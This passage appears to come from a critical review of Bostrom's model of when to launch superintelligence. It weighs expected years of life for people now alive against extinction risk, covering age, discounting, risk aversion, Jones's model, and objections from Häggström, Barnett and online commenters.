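The launch threshold depends on the death rate at the time of the launch. If people now alive were dying at 1% a year by then, as their present ages roughly suggest, the best delay in the 50% case would be about 17 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would be 8%. The result without safety progress changes less. At today's death rate, a short delay would add expected years of life if the launch risk were above 91%, compared with 97% in the model.

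The same condition also shows how much the answer varies with age. The death rates below are approximate figures for rich countries, and safety again improves by 10% a year.

| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Launch risk at which waiting stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0% |
| 65-year-old | 1% | 8% |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 32% |
| 90-year-old | 15% | 58% |

The 20-year-old has nothing to gain from a launch this year, because their death rate is already as low as superintelligence could make it in the model. That will change as they age. The 90-year-old would do better to accept a launch now, even if it were more likely to fail than succeed.

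Bostrom recognises this conflict and adds that people who are sick, poor or unhappy also have reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. If governments give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, the best delay becomes shorter. People may also care about relatives of other ages, but he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out, because the old worry about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents.

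One view of fairness favours longer delays. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little, so the old have almost nothing to gain from a launch, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and he cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

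Advances in ordinary medicine could also reduce the number of people who die during a delay. If the death rate in Bostrom's simple model were halved to 1.25% a year, the best delay in the 50% case would be 15 years. In another of his examples, age-related decline slows by 90% within five years, and about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would die in a wait of less than ten years now. More dangerous AI applications or a major war could instead raise the death rate.

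A commenter complained that Bostrom says such a medical breakthrough would change his conclusions considerably but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In the paper he doubts that such AI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. If he is wrong, a halt that stopped work on superintelligence but left medical AI alone would harm people now alive much less than one that stopped both.

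### Discounting, better lives and fear of risk

Bostrom also considers people who care less about years in the distant future, who expect life to improve after a successful launch, or who dislike gambling with their lives. The next table shows how these attitudes change the results. The best delay is again for a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What people care about | Launching now beats never launching if risk is below | Best delay |
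|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with some aversion to risk | 61% | 8.4 years |
| Years discounted at 3%, with life ten times as good | 94% | 4.1 years |

The 97% figure depends heavily on giving full weight to the distant future. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 more years of life count for about 33 years today, while 40 more years count for 18. Someone who discounts the future this much would refuse an immediate launch with even odds of catastrophe, unless life afterwards would be much better as well as longer.

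The best delay changes much less, because it depends mainly on how fast safety improves compared with how fast people die. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, people in the model would not launch immediately at a 50% risk. To have the best possible chance of reaching that life, they would wait until the risk fell to 34%, or 19% without discounting. Discounting shortens the wait here because it reduces the value of a wonderful life that starts later. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, discounting lengthens the best delay instead.

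Bostrom's main example assumes a mild aversion to risk. He remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, but someone with the attitude he assumes would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for the same gain. He takes this attitude from health economics studies, which have tested gains in life much smaller than 1,000 years.

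Someone much more cautious might accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining years. If they had the same attitude to risk over very long lives and did not discount the future, they would still accept up to a 42% risk to live 1,400 more years instead of 40. Caution therefore lowers the acceptable risk considerably, but the risk remains large. It would become small for someone who saw almost no value in living beyond a normal lifespan.

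### Extra consumption and extra years

Chad Jones reached more cautious results in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), where the main benefit of AI is faster economic growth. In his model, a planner maximising people's welfare decides how long to use an AI that carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, safety matters more as people grow richer, so the planner eventually stops using the AI.

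Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The planner should stop when that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

- If γ is 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 33%.
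- If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years. Consumption has risen by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4.4%.

According to Bostrom, Jones also found that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI reduces mortality. Suppose people discount the future at 1% a year and AI cuts their yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%. Their remaining life is then worth a third more, which would justify up to a 25% chance of extinction even if nobody became any richer. Living longer adds more value than consuming more, because extra consumption makes each year only a little more enjoyable.

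In Jones's model, delay has no benefit because a year of using AI carries the same risk whenever it happens. A 2024 forum post by T. Houlden adds to the model economic growth without AI and safety that improves through a pause or through investment. Both additions strengthen the case for waiting. At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, consumption would rise by 57% in about 23 years without any risk from AI, and each year of safety progress would make AI less dangerous to use later.

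### Preferences and consent

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of giving reckless AI developers an excuse. He objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive and replaces what those people want with an estimate of their well-being. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

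Häggström also notes that, in the model, an immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk of extinction. This is true only if safety never improves. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best delay would be 15.5 years.

His point about preferences is stronger. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If so, they care about something other than their own expected years of life, such as their children or the survival of humanity. In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that people do have such preferences, and that caring about one's children favours later launches, while caring about one's parents favours earlier ones. But he didn't address the wish for humanity to survive, which favours later launches and isn't offset by a similar concern that favours earlier ones.

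Bostrom's comparison with surgery works against him on the question of consent. A patient may accept a dangerous operation because it endangers nobody else, but whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk for everyone. Bostrom answered a commenter that a patient can use an analysis of the risks without giving up the final decision, and that the analysis is useful whoever ought to decide. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a company or government the right to act on the result.

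Häggström thinks that Bostrom can disown his conclusions whenever someone challenges them, while others use the paper to justify racing ahead. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any policy, and in the online discussion he said that a view counting only existing people is one part of a more complicated ethics. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, so Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is reasonable.

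### Killing 97% to save 3%

The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also found a disturbing implication in a footnote, where Bostrom allows the launch risk to stand for the expected share of people killed. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors then live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the second option, because the survivors could have children, even though most people would find it monstrous.

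The same applies to less extreme cases. Launching after 9.4 years at a 19% risk would mean about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% figure only as the point at which a launch stops increasing life expectancy, not as an acceptable risk. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Such killing would also produce extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people consider bad in itself.

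These are good reasons to treat the two options differently. But expected years of life don't account for them, so they support the commenter's main point. A launch may be wrong even if it gives the average person more years.

### A small sacrifice for future people

The largest omission, which Bostrom acknowledges, is an analysis that includes everyone who might live in the future. He planned one but set it aside to keep the paper from growing even longer.

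The same commenter tested how much even modest concern for future people would lengthen the best delay. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Counting only people now alive, the best delay is eight months, which gives them about 1,120 years on average and leaves a launch risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years, leaving 1,008, to make humanity more likely to survive, the world could wait about 11 years and the launch risk would fall to 6%.

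People willing to give up half of their expected years could wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter tested. That would be a large sacrifice, though if launching today carried a risk of 50% or less, they would still expect to live more than 300 years. Waiting would be pointless if safety never improved.

The 10% sacrifice is an effective answer to anyone who uses the model to argue for haste. Near the best launch date, people now alive lose very little by waiting slightly longer, while each extra year still reduces total risk considerably. One can think this exchange worthwhile without accepting the enormous numbers in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". However, the argument assumes that the sacrifice is voluntary, and a 90-year-old would give up much more than 10%.

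### Does the case for delay need more than utilitarianism?

Matthew Barnett claims that the case for delay needs non-utilitarian assumptions. Utilitarians judge a policy by the total welfare it produces, so they must count the people who would die while waiting for better medicine. If they also expect an AI civilisation to be as happy as a human one, the choice depends only on the interests of people now alive.

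Even then, Barnett's claim is too strong. Bostrom's simple model uses a narrow kind of utilitarianism that counts only years of life for existing people, and a delay of several years is still best in it when the risk is high and falling quickly. The facts matter at least as much as the ethics. At Barnett's own estimate of a 4% risk, an immediate launch is best in the model if safety improves by 10% a year. At Ryan Greenblatt's 30% risk of an AI takeover, assuming a takeover would kill everyone, the best delay is four and a half years.

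Non-utilitarian assumptions can strengthen the case for delay. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save. On that view, a developer who launches a system that kills everyone has done something far worse than a government that delays a cure. One commenter compared slower medical progress to the early retirement of a scientist who would have discovered a cure, which nobody would call killing.

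Another commenter answered that a legal ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The comparison has some force, since a government that enforces a halt actively prevents others from developing treatments. But the surgeon is trying to save one patient and endangers nobody else. If the operation might also kill everyone outside the hospital, most people would want it stopped until it was safer.
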